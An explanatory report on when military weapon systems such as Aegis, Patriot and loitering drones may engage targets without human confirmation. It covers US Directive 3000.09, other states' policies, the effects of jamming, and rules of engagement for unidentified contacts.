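# When military systems may act without human confirmation on ambiguous sensor data

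## What does it mean for a weapon to act without confirmation?

Several weapons in service can fire at an object that no person has individually approved as a target. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), names four: the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on US warships, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which search an area until they find something to attack. The first three exist mainly to stop missiles and aircraft that may arrive faster than a crew can deal with them one by one.

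Confirmation means a person's approval of one particular target before the system acts on it. A possible target is called a contact, which is an object that sensors have detected and are following, whether or not anyone has identified it. Problems arise when the sensor data are ambiguous, meaning that they fit both a threat and something harmless. Acting can include measures other than shooting. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a US Navy training text, describes a ship defence system that in automatic mode may fire, jam, or release decoys and chaff (material that reflects radar).

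An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the US Defense Department's wording, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat as the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It covers a lot of old equipment because it includes systems with a supervised automatic mode, in which the system selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.

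### From SAGE to drones

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the think tank CNAS, starts its history of American weapons with autonomous functions with the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo. From May 1943, Fido used hydrophones to detect German submarines and steer towards their sound, but a person still chose which submarine to attack.

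Computers entered air defence after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the physicist George Valley found that American radar stations used leftover wartime equipment and were so far apart that a low-flying bomber could reach almost any city. His committee wanted many radars close together, all feeding one computer. In September 1950, a radar at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts sent its signal from a passing aircraft over a telephone line to Whirlwind, MIT's experimental computer, which displayed the result on its monitor. The first computer in the full system, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), became operational in July 1958. SAGE turned radar reports into tracks, which are records of a contact's successive positions, and guided interceptors towards the contacts.

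People made the judgements in SAGE. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains that operators pointed a light gun at the screen to assign identification numbers to aircraft. Operators also ordered the engagements, but CNAS notes that SAGE could later send updates to the "shooters" with no person in between.

Weapons that could fire automatically followed around 1980. The Captor mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. Phalanx came in 1980, Aegis in 1983, and Patriot in the same decade. The Pentagon developed and tested another such weapon, a small munition called LOCAAS that could search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers, but declined to field it because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

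Drones have revived the question. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points to Ukraine, where jamming disrupts remotely piloted aircraft and so favours those that can finish an attack without a link to an operator. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on these weapons in 2023. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, adds Sudan and the Middle East to the places where weapons with autonomous functions cause concern, and reports that human oversight varies from system to system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a definition limited to the munition misses the software that links platforms together, where the lethal decision takes place.

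### One contact, six steps

Phillips's 1981 article *Battle Group Operations*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a missile launched at a US carrier group from 100 nautical miles away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about three minutes. In that time the group has to detect and track it, work out what it is and whose it is, decide whether to engage it and with which ship, and fire early enough to allow a second shot if the first misses.

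Machines do nearly all of the **detecting and tracking**, while people mostly watch. The Aegis radar can automatically detect and track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Software also merges returns from separate radars with the contact's own radio and radar emissions into one track, which the operator works from. An echo that a filter has removed never reaches a person for confirmation.

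To **classify** a contact is to decide what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, missile or ship. Recognition software in autonomous weapons compares the contact's measured features with a library of approved targets, and CNAS explains that the weapon does not attack if it finds no match. A person on a ship can overrule the classification, but nobody can do so once a searching weapon is out of communication. The only human check is then the one made when people wrote the library.

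The next step is to **identify** whose aircraft it is. The usual tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A machine can send the query and log the reply. A missing reply does not prove the aircraft is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off. People can gather information the radar lacks by calling the aircraft on the radio or checking its course against an airline route.

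Rules of engagement govern the **decide** step. These are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. On an Aegis ship, the captain can encode part of the decision in software. Scharre, who visited the Aegis training centre in Virginia for *Army of None*, says a ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors write "doctrine statements" months before a deployment. These set the conditions under which the system will act. The captain approves them and later switches them on. There are four settings for weapons.

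| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Carries out the engagement directly |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Makes the final decision |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must take a positive action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the doctrine's conditions | Watches and can intervene |

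Only the Auto-Special setting lets the system fire without human confirmation. A captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

The computer cannot launch a missile until a sailor turns a hardware key to green, which gives the launcher power. In the simulated engagements that Scharre watched, firing manually took under a minute, and Semi-Auto mode cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special mode, the missiles launched a few seconds after the sailor turned the key. The crew immediately turned it back to red, and in another run they destroyed their own missile in flight.

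So the automatic setting saves well under a minute on a single shot. It helps more when many threats arrive at once. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats, but that a watch of ten or twelve people, already busy with patrol boats and a helicopter, can miss cruise missiles coming in from several directions. Phillips expected a battle group to run several dozen engagements at once.

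### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify these arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine does its task and waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person supervises and can abort. With a human out of the loop, as Scharre uses the term, the machine does the whole task after activation without communicating back to its user.

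These labels depend only on whether the machine waits for a person and whether anyone can stop it. They don't reflect how long the person looks, what the screen shows, or whether they have any independent basis for refusing. An operator who has three seconds to decide and approves every recommendation is in the loop, while Galluch's crew, who kept a hand on the key and checked more carefully, were only on the loop.

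The commander's or operator's experience and who wrote the system's rules also matter. Aegis captains approve their own doctrine, and Galluch had eighteen years' service when he took command of a destroyer. The Patriot crews of 2003 used rules that designers had written years earlier, and a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training had to make the decision in that year's first Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft. The hardware doesn't always determine the label either. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* describes a US gun that can shoot down rockets and mortar rounds unsupervised, although current doctrine requires a person to authorise particular targets.

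Horowitz would drop the loop language. In his view, it falsely implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, since many missiles cannot be overruled after launch. He prefers to ask whether an accountable person made an informed judgement before the use of force. That fairly describes how militaries assign responsibility, but it moves the judgement to a point where the sensor contact may not yet exist. A commander who authorises a mission has seen no evidence about the particular object the weapon will later hit.

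Much of the confusion comes from whether a person approves a single target or a group. A US cluster weapon, the CBU-105, releases 40 submunitions, and each one selects its own armoured vehicle within seconds. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles, although nobody confirmed any individual vehicle. Diplomats have run into the same problem under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In a United Nations transcript of the 2026 expert talks, the chair explains that a weapon still counts as autonomous if the person sets only a category of targets and the system finds the objects within it.

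The same talks produced a long argument over whether to add "identify" to the chair's 2025 proposal, which covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the dispute, and the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes the verb. If all three verbs have to apply, a weapon could fall outside the definition when a person identifies the target, even if the weapon chooses the target and the moment by itself. The wording may yet gain legal force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the member states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without settling whether it will be binding.

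The labels do mark a useful difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the claim that Aegis already amounts to an unsupervised weapon. He argues that to make it one, the crew would have to set the ship to full automatic, point it at enemy territory and all get off.

### Why the evidence is ambiguous

Some ambiguity comes from the equipment. SAGE's engineers had to filter out clutter (unwanted echoes) that the radar's moving-target circuit had failed to cancel, and to limit noise on the telephone lines. They also had to fill gaps in coverage, because the horizon limits a radar's view, so an aircraft can fly beneath the beam. In the trial network on Cape Cod, they put the radars no more than 25 miles apart to get near-total coverage.

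Combining data creates new errors. When one ship passes a track to another, the receiving ship has to align it with its own frame of reference. Phillips lists this alignment, which navies call "gridlock", among the keys to making Aegis useful to a whole battle group. People can also attach good data to the wrong object. According to Scharre, this happened aboard the USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988. An Iranian fighter and an Iranian airliner had taken off from the same airport in close succession. The crew confused the two tracks, and the ship shot down the airliner with 290 people aboard.

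Sensor data also become outdated. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to its target's expected position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A longer flight meant a larger search area and a greater chance of encountering a different ship. Opponents also try to make sensor readings wrong, using jamming to hide contacts and decoys to imitate them.

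Even a perfect sensor would not measure what a pilot intends to do. Radar gives position and speed, and receivers pick up emissions. Many rules of engagement allow a crew to fire first on the basis of hostile intent, meaning signs that a contact is about to attack, so the crew has to infer the intent that would permit it to fire.

### Missing data and disputed meaning

Suppose an aircraft flies towards a warship and does not answer the radio. Whether it is an airliner or a fighter is a question of fact that another radar sweep or an IFF reply may settle. It is harder to tell what its silence means. Two officers can agree on every reading and still disagree about whether the aircraft is making an attack run or following an ordinary air route that passes over the ship, and more radar sweeps may not resolve that disagreement.

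Waiting is worth the lost seconds when better data are on the way, but it is worth much less when the disagreement is about how to interpret the data. Nor can data alone determine the firing threshold, which is the probability of hostility above which firing has a lower expected loss than holding fire. That threshold also depends on how bad it would be to fire on a target that isn't hostile or to hold fire on one that is.

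People disagree about what sensor data means within a crew, between allies or agencies, and between rival states. In the Vincennes case, the airliner's IFF signal and normal route suggested a civilian flight, but its course towards the ship and its silence after several warnings suggested a threat. The crew, who were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, wrongly concluded that it was hostile. CNAS attributes the mistake to cognitive overload and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That seems plausible for the mixed-up tracks, but it is less obvious for the silence, which software would also have had to interpret using rules that people wrote beforehand.

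When allies operate together, a contact may be a friendly force whose equipment and orders differ from those of the unit watching it. In the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over more than sixty Patriot batteries. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in two incidents with different causes.

Suspicion between rival states also affects how they interpret sensor data. In 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Its path and radar signature resembled those of an American submarine-launched missile, and a single missile could have been meant to blind Russian satellites at the start of a larger attack. Russian commanders took the nuclear briefcase to President Yeltsin, who discussed a response with them before they established that the rocket was harmless.

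## Which national policies let a weapon attack without confirmation?

US defence policy does not require a person to confirm each target before a weapon attacks it. The main document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), replaced a 2012 version with the same name. It governs how the military designs and tests weapons that choose their own targets, and which officials must approve them. Commanders can add stricter orders for a particular operation. For example, a weapons control status sets how certain an air defence unit must be of a contact's identity before it fires.

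### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Directive requires engineers to design weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the Directive nor its glossary defines "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not resolving this ambiguity after ten years. The judgement concerns the use of force in general, not each target, so an Aegis captain who switches on Auto-Special has exercised judgement in this sense.

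American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations on this phrase, according to *Noteworthy*, Scharre's (2023) commentary on the new text. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, so he knows the document well but is hardly a detached critic of its basic design.

The Directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the Directive sets no figures, so a commander could intend ten minutes over one road or half a day over a province.

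This duty to stop or ask is the closest the Directive comes to requiring confirmation, but doubt about a contact's identity does not trigger it. Suppose a loitering munition, still inside its permitted area and time, finds a vehicle that could be a missile launcher or a lorry. The duty does not apply, and whether the munition attacks depends on how its designers wrote the target-selection software.

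Officials must check that this software "accounts for risks to non-targets", but the Directive sets no minimum probability for an identification. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. One under secretary is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre also notes that the Pentagon softened its testing standard in 2023. Tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, whereas the 2012 standard required them to "ensure" that it did.

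### Who approves the weapon

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide before formal development begins. The group decides again before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including likely enemy countermeasures. Operators need training and a clear way to switch functions off, lawyers must have completed a review, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment starts the process again.

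These officials approve a weapon and a way of using it, sometimes years before the weapon encounters an ambiguous target. Several kinds of weapon don't need their approval.

| Weapon and use | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | An operator, who picks a single target or a specific group | No |
| Supervised defence of crewed vehicles, ships or bases against fast or massed attacks | The weapon, against equipment only | No |
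| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels | The weapon, against equipment only | No |
| Jamming and other non-lethal, non-kinetic force | The weapon, against equipment only | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |

An Aegis ship defending itself in Auto-Special mode belongs in the second row, and a loitering munition that searches for radars without supervision belongs in the last. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and their developers must document why the exemption applies.

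Scharre notes that "equipment" (the Directive's word is "materiel") includes aircraft. The restriction keeps a supervised weapon from targeting people on foot, but it does little to protect people inside a misidentified aircraft. The Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 and the two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003 would all have counted as equipment.

The 2023 text widened the exemptions. Previously the supervised weapon had to be located with the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now they may supervise it over a network. The Pentagon also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which Scharre points out is not limited to fast or massed attacks. So an uncrewed boat could fire automatically, without senior review, on a single slow contact that a person had plenty of time to examine, even though lack of time is the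 usual reason for skipping confirmation.

The Directive excludes some weapons, including mines, and that exclusion presumably would have covered the Captor and its torpedo. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS would count targeting software as a weapon system, but under the present wording the senior reviewers might never see a program that recommends targets to people, even if those people approve nearly everything it recommends.

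The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from that waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, describes a provision that requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

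Outsiders have little way of knowing how strictly officials apply the Directive. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any specific weapon with DefenseScoop (2023). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the Directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, the police or border forces.

The Directive therefore does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. The senior reviewers could approve even an unsupervised weapon designed to attack people, if they judged it lawful and consistent with the other requirements.

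### What changed in 2026

In June, President Trump ordered another rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the update should contain in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No announcement of a finished text had been found by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that the public can read. The Pentagon may have issued an update quietly, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

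Commentators disagreed about the memorandum's direction. EPIC, a privacy group, titled its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), while *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) places the memorandum among signs of a more careful approach. Both readings have some support in the text, which orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and "controllability" here means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator watching a weapon in supervised automatic mode can do both without confirming any targets, so a new Directive could meet this standard and still leave confirmation optional.

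Also in June, Bloomberg reported on a revision of American targeting doctrine. Life.ru covered the report for Russian readers in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The headline says the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars, but the summary under it mentions only a more important role for AI. Press accounts also described a Joint Chiefs document from that month, possibly the same one, as foreseeing fully autonomous systems. Such a forecast does not authorise a weapon, and although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs writes doctrine for autonomous weapons, the Directive still requires senior review of new ones.

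Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that a four-star officer will lead the command and that it will supply robotic systems to the whole military. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October.

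Sources disagree about how much the Pentagon can do without Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Senators have proposed a similar robotics command. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), negotiators had not settled that provision by 17 November, and the bill containing it expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

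The command is likely to increase the number of autonomous weapons and how quickly they arrive, but it would not change the rule on confirmation. The Army's guidance for the same project calls for "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, and each new weapon of this kind that isn't exempt adds to the work of the same few senior officials. If they can't keep up, the Pentagon would come under pressure to widen the exemptions again or use waivers.

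### Britain, China and Russia

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The second option allows an attack without confirmation. In 2026 the press reported that the government was considering no longer having people choose targets. That would be a large change in how British forces fight but a smaller change to the policy, which already lets people exercise control through preset limits.

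China has publicly supported banning a very narrow category of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, Chinese diplomats listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, it runs without human control through the entire process, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing that a military would want to buy. A drone that searches for tanks and attacks them without confirmation would fall outside the ban if its operator had a working abort button.

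Russian diplomats accept that people should keep control over weapons, but they want each state to decide what form that control takes and have argued that direct control need not be the only option. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules at the Geneva conference in November 2026, while nearly 100 countries pushed for them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

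These governments all use words such as "control", "judgment" or "involvement", which can make their policies look more alike than they are. Britain and the United States apply the requirement to how a weapon is designed and used. China focuses mainly on whether a person can stop the weapon, and Russia would let each state decide for itself. Public statements also reveal little about classified orders to units in the field, which may be much stricter or much looser than the stated policy.

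### When the radio link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when jamming cuts off its operator.

The drone can abort by flying home or coming down in an empty area. This rules out an unconfirmed attack, but it also lets anyone with a good enough jammer defeat the weapon.

Alternatively, the drone can continue against a target that a person has already chosen. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, that distance takes 18 seconds, so the operator's last look at the target is recent. The software only has to stay locked on to the same object, but even this can fail. If a tank disappears behind smoke and a tractor comes out, the software has to determine whether it is the same vehicle, and nobody will check the result.

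A more permissive rule lets the drone search for a new target when the operator has approved only an area and a category of object. After ten minutes at the same speed, the drone may be 17 kilometres from anything the operator saw. Of the rules, this one is the most useful to a commander whose enemy jams everything, but it also puts civilians at the greatest risk because the drone could mistake a van for a military vehicle.

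Under the Pentagon's 2012 Directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost its communications link, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. This rule permitted the first two designs and excluded the third. The sentence setting out this rule is missing from the 2023 text.

Removing the old sentence has a limited effect, because a weapon that starts to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 Directive requires senior review of weapons with such a mode unless another exemption applies. The 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its standard categories. But the old sentence stated exactly what engineers had to prevent, and they now have to work it out from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and a general duty to guard against failures, including lost communications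 and jamming.

The duty to stop or consult an operator also has a gap when a weapon's communications are jammed. The weapon cannot reach an operator, so it must stop if it is about to exceed its time or area limits, but an approved autonomous weapon may keep searching within them.

Jamming also weakens the exemption for remotely supervised defence. By definition, the operator of such a weapon must be able to step in before it does unacceptable damage. An operator at another site loses that ability when the network goes down. On a strict reading, the gun should then stop firing by itself, but the Directive does not state this explicitly.

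### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* later concluded that people had directed the drone to the station and that software had then selected the object to hit. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises the investigation. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image recognition on the drone, and software that appeared to use visual recognition to pick a target. They believed the target was the station's propane tanks.

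The drone's computer could analyse images without a link to an operator, but this is weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, since the same computer could help it navigate or stay locked on to something a person had chosen. The software is better evidence, because it appeared to contain a function for choosing a target. The investigators then had to show that the drone used this function on this particular flight, and wreckage is much less informative about that. An operator with a working video link might have picked out the tanks, even if the drone could have found them alone. Records of the final seconds, from the drone's memory or from radio monitoring, would be stronger evidence.

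What counts as the target also matters. If the Russian operators meant to hit the petrol station, the software only chose an aim point within it, which is close to what many guided missiles do. If they only sent the drone to the area to find something worth hitting, the drone selected the target itself. American officials would have the same problem applying their own definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only a target or specific group that an operator has selected, but the Directive does not explain how to distinguish a target from an aim point.

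The strike is weak evidence that confirmation would have saved anyone, though it is often treated as a warning about removing confirmation. According to the *Times*, people had already sent an armed drone to a petrol station. There is no sign that the software mistook the tanks for something else, and it may have found what its makers trained it to find.

Ukraine has reportedly tested its own fully autonomous drones near Bakhmut. Most civilians have left the ruined towns there, so the software is less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one than in Zaporizhzhia, where people still live. Good results near Bakhmut would not justify using the same drones in an inhabited city.

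### Should the law set a minimum?

The American rules described so far are all policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive without a vote in Congress. Supporters of a treaty want a legal minimum of human involvement that a government cannot change so easily. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, restrict the rest to military objectives, and draft binding rules within a year. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the laws of war. In dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that opaque systems and faster strikes raise the risk of error and unintended escalation. He also asks whether people should let machines kill humans at all.

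Opponents of requiring confirmation for every target reply that rivals may not follow the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes the argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Jamming strengthens this argument, since an army bound by the rule can't attack with its drones when the link fails, while an enemy that ignores it can. A strict rule would also outlaw the automatic modes that ships have used against missiles for decades. And it might achieve little if operators approved each target after a glance.

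A treaty could answer the objection about ships by allowing supervised defence against fast or massed attacks and requiring more human involvement elsewhere. Pentagon policy has drawn roughly that line since 2012, so such a rule can be written. The objection about rivals is harder to answer because compliance would be difficult to verify. A confirmed attack and an unconfirmed one can leave identical wreckage, as investigators found in Zaporizhzhia, and a software update can remove a drone's need for confirmation overnight. Inspectors would need access to code and engagement records, which militaries guard closely.

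A treaty could avoid part of this problem by restricting actions that others can observe. Inspectors could often establish that a weapon had searched for targets over a town or attacked people, but could not easily tell whether a person had approved a strike on a particular lorry. The Red Cross proposal tends towards restrictions of this kind. They would protect civilians where recognition errors do most harm, but would still permit unconfirmed attacks on equipment elsewhere.

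## What do commanders' rules say about an unidentified contact?

Even if national policy can let a weapon fire without confirmation, the crew still needs orders that cover an unidentified contact. American crews follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, which date from 1994 and last changed in 2005, according to Just Security. Much of the text is secret, but the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, reprints the unclassified parts, including the definitions that determine when a crew may fire first. These orders have become a political issue. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismissed "stupid rules of engagement", and Human Rights Watch replied the same day that such talk can seem to belittle the legal protection of civilians, as *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) recounts.

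### From standing rules to a single order

The defence secretary approves the standing rules and can add measures for a region or mission. The regional commander and the commanders below add further measures. In one of the handbook's examples, a task force commander receives rules that allow artillery fire at targets no observer can see, and forbids such fire. The system is permissive by design, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it or reserved the decision. Anyone who makes the rules stricter than the secretary approved must notify the secretary. This requirement may discourage caution a little, although the commander doesn't need permission.

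Under the Department of the Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, senior commanders set hostile criteria, such as speed, altitude and heading, that help crews label a contact hostile. The highest headquarters able to manage the engagement normally keeps the authority to identify the contact and order fire. ENGAGE is then the order to destroy one specified contact.

An ENGAGE order counts as confirmation, and headquarters can send one regardless of the general instructions in force. Those instructions matter most when no order about the individual contact arrives.

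### Free, tight and hold

The weapons control status is the general instruction for contacts that no one has ruled on individually. It has three settings.

| Status | Friendly contact | Unknown contact | Hostile contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Do not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Do not fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Do not fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |

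Under weapons tight or weapons hold, a crew may fire at an unknown contact only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under weapons hold, the same restriction applies to a hostile contact.

Weapons free and weapons tight differ only in what they allow against an unknown contact. Under weapons free, the battery may fire unless the pilot shows that the aircraft is friendly, which is difficult with a broken transponder. Under weapons tight, the battery must first establish that the aircraft is hostile. A commander who has grounded all friendly flights and expects bombers might reasonably choose weapons free, but it would be reckless with airliners overhead.

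Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, areas of sky or types of target. A battery might be "weapons free" for ballistic missiles but "weapons tight" for aircraft, because little except the occasional research rocket flies like a ballistic missile. A separate colour code shows how likely an attack is. Red means an attack is imminent or under way, but it does not change what a crew may do about an unknown contact.

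A battery that loses communications with every other unit can end up following a canceled plan. Its commander takes full responsibility for firing, normally under the last rules received, and any changes already scheduled still take effect. Suppose headquarters plans to switch from tight to free at midnight, then cancels the plan at 23:00, after the battery's radios have failed. At midnight the battery still becomes free to fire at unknown aircraft.

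### When behaviour justifies firing

Self-defence overrides all three statuses. Even under weapons hold, a crew may fire at a contact that commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. American unit commanders have an obligation as well as a right to defend their units.

The standing rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, including force used to obstruct their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. People at any level of command may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a crew can fire well before its last chance to save itself.

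Both tests concern conduct, so a crew can apply them without knowing whose aircraft it is facing. Once the authorities declare a force hostile, troops may attack its members because of who they are, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through sickness or wounds. A mistake about identity then removes the whole justification for the attack.

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains rules that any country can use. It divides hostile intent into capability and intention, and requires a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. Possible signs include aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, coming close enough to release a weapon, and illuminating a ship with radar. The handbook warns that no checklist of signs can establish hostile intent conclusively, which makes it difficult to program a computer to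 recognise it.

The rules also recommend steps that produce new evidence. A warship can call the contact, signal to it, fire warning shots, or change course and speed to see whether it keeps up its attack profile. Changing course is a particularly good test, because an aircraft on an ordinary air route has no reason to follow the ship. For checkpoints, the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* describes using signs, barriers and lasers to slow an approaching car, so that the driver's reaction gives soldiers a clue to his intent. This is much harder from a moving convoy.

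Some of these tests can mislead. Cole and colleagues count a failure to respond as a possible sign of hostile intent, so an airliner whose pilots aren't listening to the ship's frequency looks more threatening with every unanswered call. They also recommend illuminating a contact with fire control radar to test its intentions, but they list being illuminated as a sign of a threat. Two crews following the same handbook could each mistake the other's test for preparation to attack.

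Governments can also change what counts as a threat. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that under guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025, unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility counts as a threat. The guidance also drops an earlier limit under which commanders of American bases could engage a drone only inside the fence line. Surveillance is harder to establish than a drone's position because it depends partly on the operator's purpose, and a hobbyist filming near a base may fly much the same track as a spy.

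### Identification by signal or by behaviour

Except in self-defence, crews must know what they are shooting at. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before firing, defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Soldiers who lacked that certainty had to refer the decision to a superior. The card gave no percentage, so two careful officers could have applied quite different thresholds. The laws of war add a separate presumption that people and objects are civilian when their status is in doubt.

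In air defence, "positive identification" has the narrower meaning of identifying an aircraft from evidence about the aircraft itself, such as an IFF reply or a clear view of it. The Department of the Army generally prefers this method. When crews can't use it, they use procedural identification, which depends on where, when, how high and in what direction an aircraft flies. For example, planners might reserve a corridor between 10,000 and 12,000 feet for aircraft returning to base between 04:00 and 05:00. An aircraft that keeps to the corridor during that hour counts as friendly even if its transponder does not reply. Crews usually combine the two methods.

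Procedural identification shows whether a pilot is following the plan, which is only indirect evidence of whose side he is on. A damaged friendly bomber may return at the wrong height. An enemy who discovers the corridor can fly along it, and a civilian pilot may never have heard of it.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. Unless someone can see the aircraft or recognise its emissions, the crew has to infer hostility from the absence of friendly signals and from suspicious behaviour.

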